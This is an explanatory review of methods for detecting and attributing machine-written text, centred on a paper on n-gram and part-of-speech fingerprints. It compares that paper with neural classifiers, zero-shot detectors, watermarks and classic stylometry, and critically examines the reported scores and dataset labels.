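# "Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints": detecting machine text with simple features

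## Detecting machine-written text before May 2024

Machine-text detection means deciding whether a person or a large language model wrote a text. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). A related task, attribution, is to work out which model wrote it. McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) reported in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* that a small classifier could do both well on several public test collections by counting short sequences of characters, words and parts of speech. A model's fingerprint, in their sense, is the unplanned pattern in how often it uses each of these sequences. The result was surprising because much more complex methods had done best in the most thorough comparison up to then.

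People worried about generated text before ChatGPT. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, pointed to fake public comments against net neutrality produced with a simple generation system. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, listed election manipulation by bots, fake news, and cheating on essays and coding assignments. They also noted that developers who train new models on web pages want to keep synthetic text out because it is often worse than human text.

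Readers cannot reliably identify machine-written text unaided. In *MAGE*, Yafu Li, Qintong Li and colleagues (2023) gave a mixed set of texts to three annotators with training in linguistics. The annotators recognised 61% of the human texts and 48% of the machine ones, only slightly better than chance. ChatGPT, given the same task, labelled almost everything human.

### Scoring a detector

Most of the numbers in this field come from a table like the following one, whose counts are invented.

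| | Labelled human | Labelled machine |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human texts | 90 | 10 |
| 100 machine texts | 20 | 80 |

Human recall is the share of human texts that the detector labels human, here 0.90. Machine recall is the share of machine texts that it labels machine, here 0.80. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts that it wrongly labels machine. Since every human text gets one label or the other, this rate is one minus human recall, here 0.10.

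Precision for the machine class is the share of texts labelled machine that are machine-written. In the table's machine column, that is 80 of 90 texts, or 0.89. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one class, 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall). It is 0.84 here, and a perfect detector would score 1.

Most detectors give each text a score and label it machine-written if the score passes a threshold, so all these figures depend on the threshold chosen. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text gets a higher machine score than a randomly chosen human text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

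A detector can score well on both F1 and AUROC and still do harm in use. If a school ran the invented detector on 1,000 essays, 50 of them machine-written, it would catch 40 of those but also flag 95 of the 950 honest essays, so about 70% of the accused students would be innocent. For this reason, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) argued in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* that researchers should report how much machine text a detector catches at a very low false-positive rate, and they used 0.01%. They also cited a test in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged between 48% and 76% of English-exam essays by non-native speakers.

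### Three approaches

The most common approach was to train a neural classifier. Researchers take a language model already trained on a large body of text, then train it further on thousands of passages labelled human or machine, adjusting its internal weights until it predicts the labels. They don't have to specify what to look for. But Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *DetectGPT* that such classifiers tend to overfit to the topics and source models in their training data, and that each new model may require a new classifier. Even OpenAI's own classifier, released in January 2023, caught only 26% of machine texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones.

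Zero-shot methods need no labelled examples. They test how probable a text is under a language model, on the reasoning that a model tends to choose words to which it gives high probability. DetectGPT, the method of Mitchell and colleagues, refines this in a procedure that *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) condenses to three steps: perturb, score, compare. A second model masks short spans of the passage and fills them in again, which yields up to 100 slightly different versions. The detector then computes

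d = log p(original) − average of log p(rewritten versions),

where p is the probability under the suspected source model. Small changes to a machine text usually make it less probable, so d is large. Changes to a human text may push the probability either way, and d stays near zero. On news articles generated by GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters (adjustable weights), this raised AUROC from 0.81 for the best earlier zero-shot method to 0.95. But it works best with access to the source model's probabilities, which ChatGPT did not provide. When Li and colleagues scored texts with one fixed model, DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.92 on that model's own output and 0.57 on a mixture from many models.

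Detecting machine text by its probability has another weakness, which Hans and colleagues named the capybara problem. If a user requests a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, the answer will contain improbable words whether a person or a model writes it, and a detector without access to the prompt may classify it as human. Their method, Binoculars, divides the text's improbability under one model by a baseline, which is how improbable a closely related model's predictions are under the first. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, without training on ChatGPT output. It appeared months before the fingerprint paper and was probably the strongest zero-shot detector of its time.

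A watermark is a statistical signal that the developer adds to the text while the model generates it. In the scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the previous token seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list. The program then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens before choosing one. Anyone who knows the rule can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. With lists of equal size, 200 tokens of ordinary text should contain about 100 green ones; the watermarked texts averaged about 160. The detector flags a text when the count is four standard deviations above expectation, at about 128, which in theory happens by chance in 3 of 100,000 texts. In one experiment it caught 98.4% of watermarked texts. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), which proposes a rival scheme, reports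 that the test's measured false-positive rates exceeded the theoretical ones. Text with little room for choice is also hard to mark, since after "Barack" a model will nearly always write "Obama". The method also needs the cooperation of whoever runs the model, which classifiers and zero-shot methods do not.

### Author identification

Scholars were counting words to settle authorship disputes long before language models existed. The classic case is the *Federalist* papers, 77 newspaper essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788. Hamilton and Madison both had a claim to the same 12 essays. Their styles were so similar that their undisputed essays averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words per sentence.

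Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, looked for words whose rate depends on the writer and hardly at all on the subject. Hamilton and Madison both used "war" often in essays about armies and seldom in essays about voting, so it didn't help tell them apart. Function words, such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions, were much steadier. The best was "upon", which Hamilton used about 3 times per thousand words and Madison about once per six thousand. In one of their analyses, Mosteller and Wallace chose and weighted the words using about half the papers of known authorship, then checked the result on the other half, because features chosen for doing well on one set of texts usually do worse on the next. They concluded that Madison wrote all 12 of the disputed Federalist papers.

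This was a closed-set problem, meaning that the true author was certain to be one of the listed candidates. A teacher with a suspicious essay seldom has that certainty. When the two statisticians first presented the work, TIME raised the possibility that Hamilton had written the papers and Madison had later edited them and removed every "upon". Editing can remove the evidence this kind of identification relies on, including in machine text.

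Later work extended the counting from single words to n-grams, which are sequences of n neighbouring items. The word 2-grams (or bigrams) in "the cat sat" are "the cat" and "cat sat", and the character 3-grams in "upon" are "upo" and "pon". The items can also be part-of-speech (POS) tags, which label each word's grammatical class. "The cat sat" and "a judge resigned" both become determiner, noun, verb. POS n-grams therefore discard most of the subject matter but keep the sentence's grammatical structure.

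### Counting style in machine text

Researchers had compared n-gram frequencies in real and generated articles as early as 2008. By 2019, such counts appeared less effective than a language model's predictions. GLTR, a tool by Gehrmann and colleagues, colours each word by its rank in a model's predictions: green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for the rest. Generated text is mostly green and yellow. With these colours, 35 students improved from 54% to 72% accuracy at telling real from generated texts. In a separate test, Gehrmann and colleagues trained simple classifiers on four sources of text and tested them on two others. A classifier using the rank groups reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.63 for one using word counts. This test put word counts at a disadvantage, because there were only 50 articles per source and the sources ranged from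 children's books to automated sports reports, so vocabulary learned from some was of little help with the rest.

Style features did far better on a narrower problem. *Distinguishing ChatGPT(-3.5, -4)-generated and human-written papers through Japanese stylometric analysis* (Zaitsu and Jin, 2023) compared excerpts from 72 Japanese psychology papers with 72 texts by GPT-3.5 and 72 by GPT-4, written under the same titles. Zaitsu and Jin counted POS bigrams, pairs of grammatical particles, the positions of commas and the rates of function words. They trained a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, on 215 texts and tested it on the remaining one. Repeating this for every text, they found that it labelled all 216 correctly. With ten larger test groups, mean accuracy was 96.3%. Function words alone gave 98.1% in the first test. GPT-4's texts were no closer to the human ones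 than GPT-3.5's, an early hint that more capable models don't necessarily write more like people.

This was a small study of one kind of writing, and the 72 papers came from only 36 authors, so the classifier had often been trained on another paper by the same person. But *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* (Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that similar features also generally separated 100 public comments by people from 350 texts by seven newer models.

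The strongest evidence against simple features came from Li and colleagues. Their dataset, which the fingerprint paper calls Deepfake, contains about 448,000 texts from ten domains, or kinds of text, such as news, restaurant reviews and Reddit answers. The machine texts come from 27 models in seven groups. These groups correspond roughly to model families, which are models from one developer that share a design or training line, such as LLaMA 13B, 30B and 65B (the numbers give the parameters in billions). The team compared four detectors on increasingly hard tasks. Two of them were FastText, a light classifier that used only word bigrams, and Longformer, a neural classifier built on a pre-trained language model. The figures below are the average of human recall and machine recall.

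| Detector | One domain, one model | All domains and models | Models not seen in training | Domains not seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | 94.5% | 78.8% | 68.6% | 63.5% |
| GLTR features | 87.5% | 55.4% | 57.5% | 56.5% |
| DetectGPT | 86.4% | 60.5% | 62.3% | 60.5% |
| Longformer | 96.6% | 90.5% | 86.6% | 68.4% |

Word pairs worked almost as well as a neural network when the texts came from a single domain and a single model. They did much worse than the network on more varied texts, perhaps because word pairs reflect so much of the subject matter, as "war" did for Hamilton and Madison. In new domains, Longformer wrongly flagged 61.95% of human texts. Its AUROC there was still 0.93, so it ranked most texts correctly, but its threshold was badly set. Resetting the threshold with 0.1% of the data from the new domains (four texts, in the case of one Reddit forum) raised its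 average recall from 68.4% to 81.8%.

Li and colleagues also compared the grammar of human and machine text. Within one domain and one model, the frequencies of part-of-speech tags and other linguistic categories differed noticeably. The difference shrank as they added domains and models, and they found no significant difference when they pooled all the data. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes the human and machine texts in Li and colleagues' collection as stylistically much closer than those in two comparable collections, and surface word cues as insufficient for reliable detection.

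However, pooling text from several models can hide how each one differs from human writers. If one model uses more nouns than people do and another uses fewer, their average may look human. McGovern and colleagues therefore examined models and model families one at a time, treating each model as an author with its own style.

### The paper and its two versions

Hope McGovern was at the Cambridge Computer Lab, Rickard Stureborg at Duke University, Yoshi Suhara at NVIDIA and Dimitris Alikaniotis at Grammarly, the maker of writing software. The first three did the work while at Grammarly. The team posted a preprint in May 2024. A shorter version, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Language Models are Leaving Fingerprints*, appeared in the proceedings of a workshop on detecting generated content, held in Abu Dhabi in January 2025. The two share a title and a central claim,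 but much of the evidence differs:

- The preprint analyses five public datasets: Deepfake, Outfox, HC3, Ghostbuster and M4. The published version leaves out M4.
- The preprint also tries features from BERT, a pre-trained language model, alongside the n-gram counts. The published version uses the counts alone.
- Only the preprint tests the classifier on texts altered to escape detection, and only the preprint has a feature ablation, which measures how well each type of n-gram does by itself.
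- The preprint describes an attempt to remove the fingerprints by further training, with no consistent success. The published version omits the experiment, though a stray sentence about the fine-tuning remains in its appendix.
- The published version adds a test on GPT-4. The preprint had listed the lack of GPT-4 data among its limitations.

The abstracts also differ. The preprint's abstract says that models tuned for chat are easier to detect than standard ones, and suggests that training data may directly cause the fingerprints. The later abstract omits both claims and cautions that a detector trained on one model performs poorly on text from an unrelated one. Anyone who cites the paper on resistance to paraphrasing, or on how hard fingerprints are to remove, is relying on the preprint alone.

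## The method and what it detected

In the classifier, a tagger labels every word with its part of speech, a program counts n-grams of characters, words and tags, and a set of decision trees learns which counts distinguish one author from another. McGovern and colleagues expected word n-grams to capture function words and subject vocabulary, and tag n-grams to capture style regardless of subject. They expected character n-grams to roughly match the word pieces from which many models build their text.

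### From a sentence to counts

Take the sentence "The old judge read the long letter." Its tags are determiner, adjective, noun, verb, determiner, adjective, noun, punctuation, which gives these POS bigrams:

| POS bigram | In the sentence | Count |
|---|---|---|
| determiner, adjective | The old; the long | 2 |
| adjective, noun | old judge; long letter | 2 |
| noun, verb | judge read | 1 |
| verb, determiner | read the | 1 |
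| noun, punctuation | letter. | 1 |

Texts in the paper are usually 300 to 500 words long, enough for these counts to form a profile. McGovern and colleagues kept at most 2,000 n-grams of each kind, so each text becomes a list of up to 6,000 numbers. They do not say whether they divided the counts by text length. If they did not, the trees could also learn from length, which has little to do with style.

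Both versions of the paper are inconsistent about the n-gram lengths. The main text lists character n-grams of 3 to 5 characters and word and tag n-grams of 2 to 4 items, while the appendix lists 2 to 4 for characters and 3 to 5 for words and tags, which would exclude the bigrams above. Either way, the word features leave out single words, which Mosteller and Wallace relied on. A word like "upon" can count only as part of a word n-gram or through its character n-grams.

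### Boosted trees

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about these numbers. The first might be whether "adjective, noun" occurs more than 25 times in the text (the threshold is invented). If so, the next might be whether the letters "ing" occur more than 12 times. After at most eight questions the text reaches a leaf, an end point with a score. A positive score counts towards "machine" and a negative one towards "human".

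One tree of this kind is a crude judge. Gradient boosting adds up many of them, building each new tree to correct the errors of the sum so far. If F is a text's running score, the estimated probability that a machine wrote it is p = 1/(1 + e^−F). In each round the program calculates the error y − p for every training text, where y is 1 for machine and 0 for human. It then fits a new tree h to those errors and updates the score:

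F(new) = F(old) + 0.2 × h.

Suppose a machine text starts at F = 0, so p is 0.5. If the first tree puts it in a leaf worth +2, the learning rate of 0.2 scales that to 0.4, so F rises to 0.4 and p to about 0.60. This scaling keeps any one of the classifier's 90 trees from dominating.

Other settings limit memorising. Each tree learns from a random 80% of the training texts, and the feature for each question comes from a random subset, about 77 if there are 6,000 features. Every leaf must hold at least 30 texts. McGovern and colleagues trained on up to 5,000 texts per class (one model or "human") and found that adding more didn't improve results. In early trials two other standard classifiers, logistic regression and a support vector machine, scored about as well, so the counts seem to matter more than the choice of classifier.

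### The datasets

- Deepfake is the *MAGE* collection of Li and colleagues.
- OUTFOX has about 15,000 essay questions, each with an essay by an American school pupil and essays by ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) and FLAN-T5, an open model from Google.
- HC3 has 24,322 English questions, on subjects from finance to medicine, with answers from people and from ChatGPT.
- Ghostbuster has stories, Reuters news and student essays, with counterparts by ChatGPT and by Claude, Anthropic's model.
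- M4 comes from Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023), in *M4*. It covers seven languages and six models, with English texts from Wikipedia, WikiHow, Reddit, paper abstracts and peer reviews.

### What the detection scores stand for

The paper opens with a comparison between its classifier and the best neural detector that the creators of each dataset had reported.

| Dataset | Best published detector | N-gram classifier, F1 | N-gram classifier, AUROC |
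|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | AUROC 0.990 | 0.947 | 0.943 |
| HC3 | F1 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.996 |
| Ghostbuster | F1 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| OUTFOX | F1 0.969 | 0.987 | 0.987 |

These scores are impressive for a program that counts letters and tags, but the full results in the appendix of McGovern and colleagues' preprint suggest that the n-gram figures come from tests with one generator at a time. HC3 contains machine text only from ChatGPT. The Ghostbuster figure matches the rows for ChatGPT; those for Claude range from 0.95 to 0.98. The Deepfake figure is closest to the row for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI, with all ten domains mixed (0.95). Longformer, the neural detector in the Deepfake comparison, achieved its AUROC of 0.99 with all 27 models mixed together.

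OUTFOX is the only dataset where the n-gram classifier supposedly beat the published score, with 0.987 against 0.969. However, 0.987 matches no row in the full results, which give an F1 of 0.98 for text-davinci-003 and 0.95 for each of the other two models. Only the text-davinci-003 result is higher than the published score.

In a harder test, also in the appendix, the classifier had to separate human text from the pooled output of a whole model family, and F1 fell to between 0.70 and 0.95. The table compares these scores with those from tests on single models, again with all domains mixed.

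| Family | One model alone, average recall | Whole family, average recall | Whole family, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | 0.95 (GPT-J) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| OPT | 0.96 (30B) | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| GLM | 0.88 (130B) | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| FLAN-T5 | 0.85 (XXL) | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| LLaMA | 0.85 (65B) | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| BigScience | not reported | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| OpenAI | 0.91 (GPT-3.5 Turbo), 0.83 (text-davinci-003) | 0.73 | 0.70 |

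Average recall is the safer figure for the single models. The appendix gives LLaMA 65B an F1 of 0.92, with a human recall of 0.94 and a machine recall of 0.75. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, those recalls would give an F1 of at most 0.86, so the test set was probably unbalanced. GLM is a useful check because its "family" has only one member. Its F1 is 0.94 in one test and 0.86 in the other, but its average recall is nearly the same in both.

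Pooling barely lowers performance for LLaMA and FLAN-T5 but lowers it considerably for OPT and OpenAI. This fits the idea of a family fingerprint, because LLaMA and FLAN-T5 are also the families whose members use the most similar grammar. Prompting was another source of variety in the OpenAI texts. For *MAGE*, Li and colleagues used three kinds of prompt with the OpenAI models, two of them designed specifically for those models.

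The same dataset paper offers a fairer comparison than the headline one, because Li and colleagues also trained one detector per family with all domains mixed. Longformer's average recall was 96.1%, while FastText, a light classifier that uses word bigrams, reached 83.0%. The n-gram classifier's seven results average 84%, or 82% if larger families count for more. So the n-gram classifier, probably trained on far fewer texts, did about as well on this task as FastText, whose results had seemed to show the weakness of simple features.

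### Which features did the work

To find out which n-grams mattered, McGovern and colleagues retrained the classifier on one kind at a time. They did this for GPT-J's text in all ten domains and for FLAN-T5's essays in OUTFOX.

| Features | GPT-J, F1 | GPT-J, AUROC | FLAN-T5, F1 | FLAN-T5, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Words | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
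| POS tags | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| All three | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A classifier that uses only the order of parts of speech, and none of the words, scores 0.88, so grammar alone is a strong clue. Word sequences do worse, especially across ten domains, where they depend heavily on the topic. They would do even worse if the sequences are three to five words long, as the appendix says, because few phrases of that length recur in a short text.

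Grammar adds nothing measurable to the character counts, which do slightly better without it. Perhaps the weaker features crowd out the better ones, because each split in a decision tree is chosen from a few random features. Short character sequences already contain some grammar, through endings such as "-ing" and "-ed" and through small words. McGovern and colleagues suggest that they also pick up the word pieces a model uses most. They can also pick up stray spaces and odd punctuation, which may come from how the texts were collected rather than from style. The ablation can't separate these explanations, but it does make it hard to argue that the detector relies mainly on grammar.

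### Telling the models apart

For attribution, the classifier had to identify which of three candidates, a human and two models, wrote each text. Its mean F1 was 0.94 on Ghostbuster and 0.91 on OUTFOX, compared with about 0.33 for guessing.

The labels in this table are unreliable. It lists ChatGPT and FLAN-T5 as the models in Ghostbuster, and ChatGPT and Claude as those in OUTFOX, but the dataset descriptions place Claude in Ghostbuster and FLAN-T5 in OUTFOX. Either the two model names or the two dataset names appear to be swapped. The introduction also cites the table as evidence that the method can recognise LLaMA, which is not in it. These errors don't change the general result, but they make it unclear which score belongs to which pair of models.

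People do badly at this kind of task. Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2024), in *M4GT-Bench*, showed language-processing researchers five examples and asked them to assign further texts to one of four sources. They were right 21% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. The classifier had thousands of examples to learn from. Its task was also easier, because every text came from one of three known sources, and the two models among them were from different developers. McGovern and colleagues do not report testing whether it could tell one LLaMA model from another.

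### GPT-4 and Cohere

McGovern and colleagues added the GPT-4 test to address the suspicion that fingerprints fade as models improve. The classifier separated GPT-4 from human text with an F1 of 0.98. In a three-way test of GPT-4, Cohere's model and human text, the F1 scores were 0.96, 0.94 and 0.95, respectively.

The texts came from a detection contest held with the same 2025 workshop. The organisers built the training data by merging HC3, MAGE and M4GT-Bench (Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues, 2025, *GenAI Content Detection Task 1*). All the GPT-4 text comes from M4GT-Bench, whereas 62% of the human text comes from the other two. McGovern and colleagues do not specify which human texts they used. If they sampled from the whole pool, the classifier could raise its score by labelling restaurant reviews or financial advice as human, without learning much about GPT-4. An entry under the name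 "hmcgovern", presumably from the paper's first author, came 21st in the contest, with a mean F1 of 0.68 against 0.73 for the organisers' baseline. The organisers do not describe the system behind that entry, so it may not have been this classifier, and the contest's test texts came from different sources and mostly from other models.

The result for Cohere is stranger. In the preprint, the same method had an AUROC of only 0.64 on Cohere's texts in M4, by far its worst score, and detected a third of them. McGovern and colleagues suggested that Cohere's language might vary unusually from one domain to the next. But Wang and colleagues, who created the dataset, had found that Cohere used the fewest distinct words and word pairs of the six models.

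The later test did not involve a new Cohere model either. M4GT-Bench extends M4, and Wang and colleagues newly generated only the GPT-4 texts and a set of student essays in English for it, so much of the Cohere text behind the 0.94 is probably the same text that gave 0.64. The human texts did change. M4GT-Bench has many more of them, and Wang and colleagues removed runs of commas, repeated line breaks and other debris. Other detectors also did not have this trouble with M4. The same boosted trees reached 0.94 on Cohere when they used BERT features instead of n-grams. The low score seems more likely to reflect that sample or training run than a property of Cohere's text, and a single result of this kind may shift considerably with the choice of texts.

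### Drawing and measuring a fingerprint

McGovern and colleagues draw each fingerprint as a wheel with 17 spokes, one for each part of speech. The distance from the hub along each spoke is the share of the model's words in that class, from 0 to 20%. The spokes are ordered from the most common class in human writing to the least common, so human text would trace a smooth spiral, and bumps show where a model differs from human writing. The three LLaMA wheels look nearly identical, while the OPT wheels differ visibly from one another.

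To put a number on the difference, they use the Jensen-Shannon divergence between human and machine text. If pᵢ is the share of class i in human text and qᵢ its share in the model's text, and mᵢ is the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ).

The divergence is 0 when the two profiles are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. As a simplified example, if nouns made up 20% of people's words and 30% of a model's, and all other words were grouped into one class, the divergence would be about 0.01.

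For parts of speech in Deepfake, the values range from 0.053 to 0.056 for the LLaMA models and from 0.048 to 0.162 for the OPT models. These differences are large compared with the noun example, and larger than they look in the wheels. McGovern and colleagues may have reported the square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the measure used in *MAGE*. The distance in the noun example would be 0.10. The order of the models is the same either way.

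Each value measures how far a model's text is from human text, but not in which direction, so similar values within a family don't prove that its models share a fingerprint. A model that uses too many nouns and one that uses too few can be equally far from human text. Models from different families can also have the same value: LLaMA 65B and a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model are both at 0.053, and GLM-130B and LLaMA 30B are both at 0.055. Showing that two models are alike would require measuring the divergence between them, which McGovern and colleagues do not report. The wheels are better evidence on this point because they show direction.

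A model's distance from human grammar partly predicts how easily its text is detected. Among the seven models that the preprint tests individually on mixed domains, text-davinci-003 is the closest to human text (0.049) and has the lowest average recall, 0.83. OPT 30B is the furthest (0.107) and has the highest, 0.96. There are exceptions, such as FLAN-T5. A chat version of LLaMA 13B was also slightly closer to human tag frequencies than the original but easier to detect.

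The values also depend on the human texts. ChatGPT's value is 0.056 in Deepfake, which covers ten domains, and 0.182 in OUTFOX, where its text is compared only with school essays. A fingerprint in this sense is relative to a particular body of human writing, and part of it changes with the task.

### A similar recipe in a contest

An independent team entered a closely related system in the 2025 round of PAN, a series of contests in author identification. In *StylOch at PAN*, Ochab, Matias and colleagues (2025) counted n-grams of POS tags and of words in their dictionary form, along with pairs of grammatically linked words and features such as tense and number. They had about 4,600 features and, like McGovern and colleagues, used gradient-boosted trees. They left out character n-grams, the strongest set in the ablation. They trained the system on 563,571 texts.

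The contest was harder than the tests in the fingerprint paper. Fourteen models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, wrote its machine-made essays and imitations of 19th-century novels. The test also reused news articles from the previous year's contest, and the organisers had disguised some of the machine texts. StylOch came 15th of 24, according to *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

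| System | Mean of five scores | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner (a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter language model) | 0.989 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Baseline counting n-grams | 0.922 | 10.6% | 9.3% |
| StylOch | 0.897 | 12.4% | 15.0% |
| Binoculars | 0.863 | 26.3% | 17.3% |

StylOch did better than Binoculars, a strong zero-shot method whose threshold the organisers had set for accuracy rather than for few false alarms. But it did worse than the organisers' even simpler baseline, a linear classifier on the top 1,000 n-grams, weighted to favour those that are frequent in one text and rare in the others. That baseline was trained on about 3,600 texts, all from the contest's data. Only 4% of StylOch's training texts came from there, which may be why its half a million extra texts did not help.

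## Whether fingerprints survive new subjects, new models and rewriting

In nearly all the tests so far, the classifier was tested on the same kinds of text, from the same models, as it was trained on. In practice, the text may cover a new subject or come from a newly released model, and people may have edited it. The evidence suggests that fingerprints carry over to new subjects better than to new models, and that paraphrasing weakens them but doesn't erase them.

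### New subjects

McGovern and colleagues took the largest model in each of the seven Deepfake families and trained a classifier on nine of the ten domains. They compared its F1 on new texts from those nine with its F1 on the tenth. For most models the score was slightly lower in the new domain, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This doesn't rule out a drop. McGovern and colleagues called a difference "not significant" if the 95% confidence intervals of the two scores overlapped, but intervals can overlap even when a difference is significant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that F1 is 0.95 in the familiar domains and 0.91 in the new one, each give or take 0.025. The intervals overlap between 0.925 and 0.935. But the margin of error for the difference between two independent scores is √(0.025² + 0.025²), or about 0.035, so the drop of 0.04 is significant. Looking at each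 model separately also ignores that scores fell for most of them.

In the preprint, McGovern and colleagues trained on four of HC3's five domains and tested on the fifth, taking each domain in turn. Mean F1 fell from 0.985, when the training texts included the tested domain, to 0.818. It fell least for medicine (to 0.941) and most for finance (0.751) and computer science articles from Wikipedia (0.739). The published version omits this result but still describes fingerprints as robust across domains.

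The difference may arise because the Deepfake classifier learned from nine kinds of text and the HC3 classifier from only four. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Who's Behind the Text?*, which tests a neural attribution method called DA-MTL on two collections. Its accuracy fell from 99.9% on news to 62.2% on essays when it was trained on news alone, but only from 99.6% to 95.3% on two new domains when it was trained on four. The collections also contain different models, so the comparison is rough.

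Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another. The datasets were HC3 and ELI5, which pairs answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" with answers by Mistral-7B, a small open model. The researchers matched the lengths of human and machine answers to within 20%, so that detectors couldn't rely on length. The table gives AUROC.

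| Detector | HC3 to HC3 | HC3 to ELI5 | ELI5 to ELI5 | ELI5 to HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 22 hand-made features | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Boosted trees, over 60 features | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Small neural network for runs of 2 to 5 tokens | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| RoBERTa, a fine-tuned language model | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The 22 features include sentence length, punctuation and repeated word pairs. The longer list adds parts of speech, function words and how predictable each sentence is to GPT-2, an early language model. None of these detectors is the fingerprint classifier, but the small network is fairly similar to it because both look for short sequences. The network's score was almost perfect on its own dataset and about 0.16 lower on the other. RoBERTa ranked texts well in both directions, but with its default threshold, the version trained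 on HC3 labelled only 80% of the ELI5 texts correctly.

The subject and the model change together here, so the cause is hard to identify. Baidya and colleagues mainly blame the subject, because RoBERTa still scored at least 0.976 when five models it had not trained on answered HC3 questions. But about 69% of their HC3 questions come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5, so the subjects overlap heavily. For the hand-made features, the change from ChatGPT to Mistral may have mattered more than the change of subject.

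### New models

The fingerprint classifier failed almost completely on text from an unfamiliar model family. In seven trials, McGovern and colleagues trained it to distinguish the text of one randomly chosen Deepfake model from human writing. They then tested it on a model from the same family in a new domain, and on a model from a different family in the familiar domains. Machine recall fell by 0.01 for the same family and by 0.62 for a different family. AUROC did not change for the same family but fell by 0.44 for a different family, which would leave a detector that started at 0.95 close to chance.

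Recall on human text barely changed in either test. The classifier had learned to recognise patterns in one model's text and labelled most other text as human. An unfamiliar model therefore leads the classifier to miss machine text, not to falsely flag human text. F1 fell by only 0.21 across families, which understates the failure. That figure is consistent with an F1 calculated for the human class; for the machine class, the drop would have been about 0.5.

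The result for related models is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Of the 26 Deepfake models whose fingerprints McGovern and colleagues measured, 17 belong to the LLaMA, OPT and FLAN-T5 families, whose members are mostly different sizes of one generation. A detector in use also has to recognize text from the next generation of models.

Ko and colleagues built a benchmark for that problem, covering the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. They train attribution methods on the oldest version in each family, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and test them on three later versions, up to GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. All the models receive the same prompts and write 90 to 220 words of plain prose, without headings or lists that could identify the model.

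Their own method, ATLAS, starts from a language model with 7 billion parameters. For each family they train a small add-on that makes this model better at predicting the family's text. To attribute a passage, the program calculates the probability of every token under each add-on. If pₖ is the probability under the add-on for family k, then in its basic form the family's score for that token is

rₖ = the product, over every other family j, of min(pₖ/pⱼ, 1).

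If a token has a probability of 0.2 under the GPT add-on and 0.1 under the other four, GPT scores 1 and each of the others scores 0.5. The program averages the scores over all tokens and chooses the family with the highest average. No token can score above 1, so a few unusual words can't determine the result.

The table compares ATLAS with three earlier methods. One, from *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025), is a neural text encoder fine-tuned to recognise which model wrote a text. Another, Sniffer, compares how probable the text's words are under several language models. Guessing would score 20%.

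| Method | Familiar conditions | New subjects | New versions | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 99.7% | 98.0% | 84.3% | 74.3% |
| Sun and colleagues | 99.6% | 95.0% | 72.0% | 65.3% |
| DA-MTL | 99.6% | 95.3% | 71.1% | 65.0% |
| Sniffer | 76.0% | 64.5% | 52.0% | 47.6% |

Accuracy fell far more on new model versions than on new subjects, even though the test of new subjects also changed the style of the prompt. Model size made almost no difference. On another collection, ATLAS's accuracy dropped only from 99.8% to 99.7% when versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with about 70 billion parameters replaced the small ones used in training. This supports McGovern and colleagues' finding about related models, but only within a generation. Some of the fingerprint carries over from one version to the next, since even 72% is far above chance. Ko and colleagues did not test an n-gram classifier,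 so this benchmark can't show how quickly one would become outdated.

The mistakes were also uneven, with ATLAS attributing 32.5% of the texts by newer Gemini models to Claude, and 52.5% when the subject was new as well. Accuracy fell further with each later version. More training data helped only a little. ATLAS reached 80.1% accuracy on new versions with 1,000 texts per family, and 84.4% in a comparable run with about 30,000.

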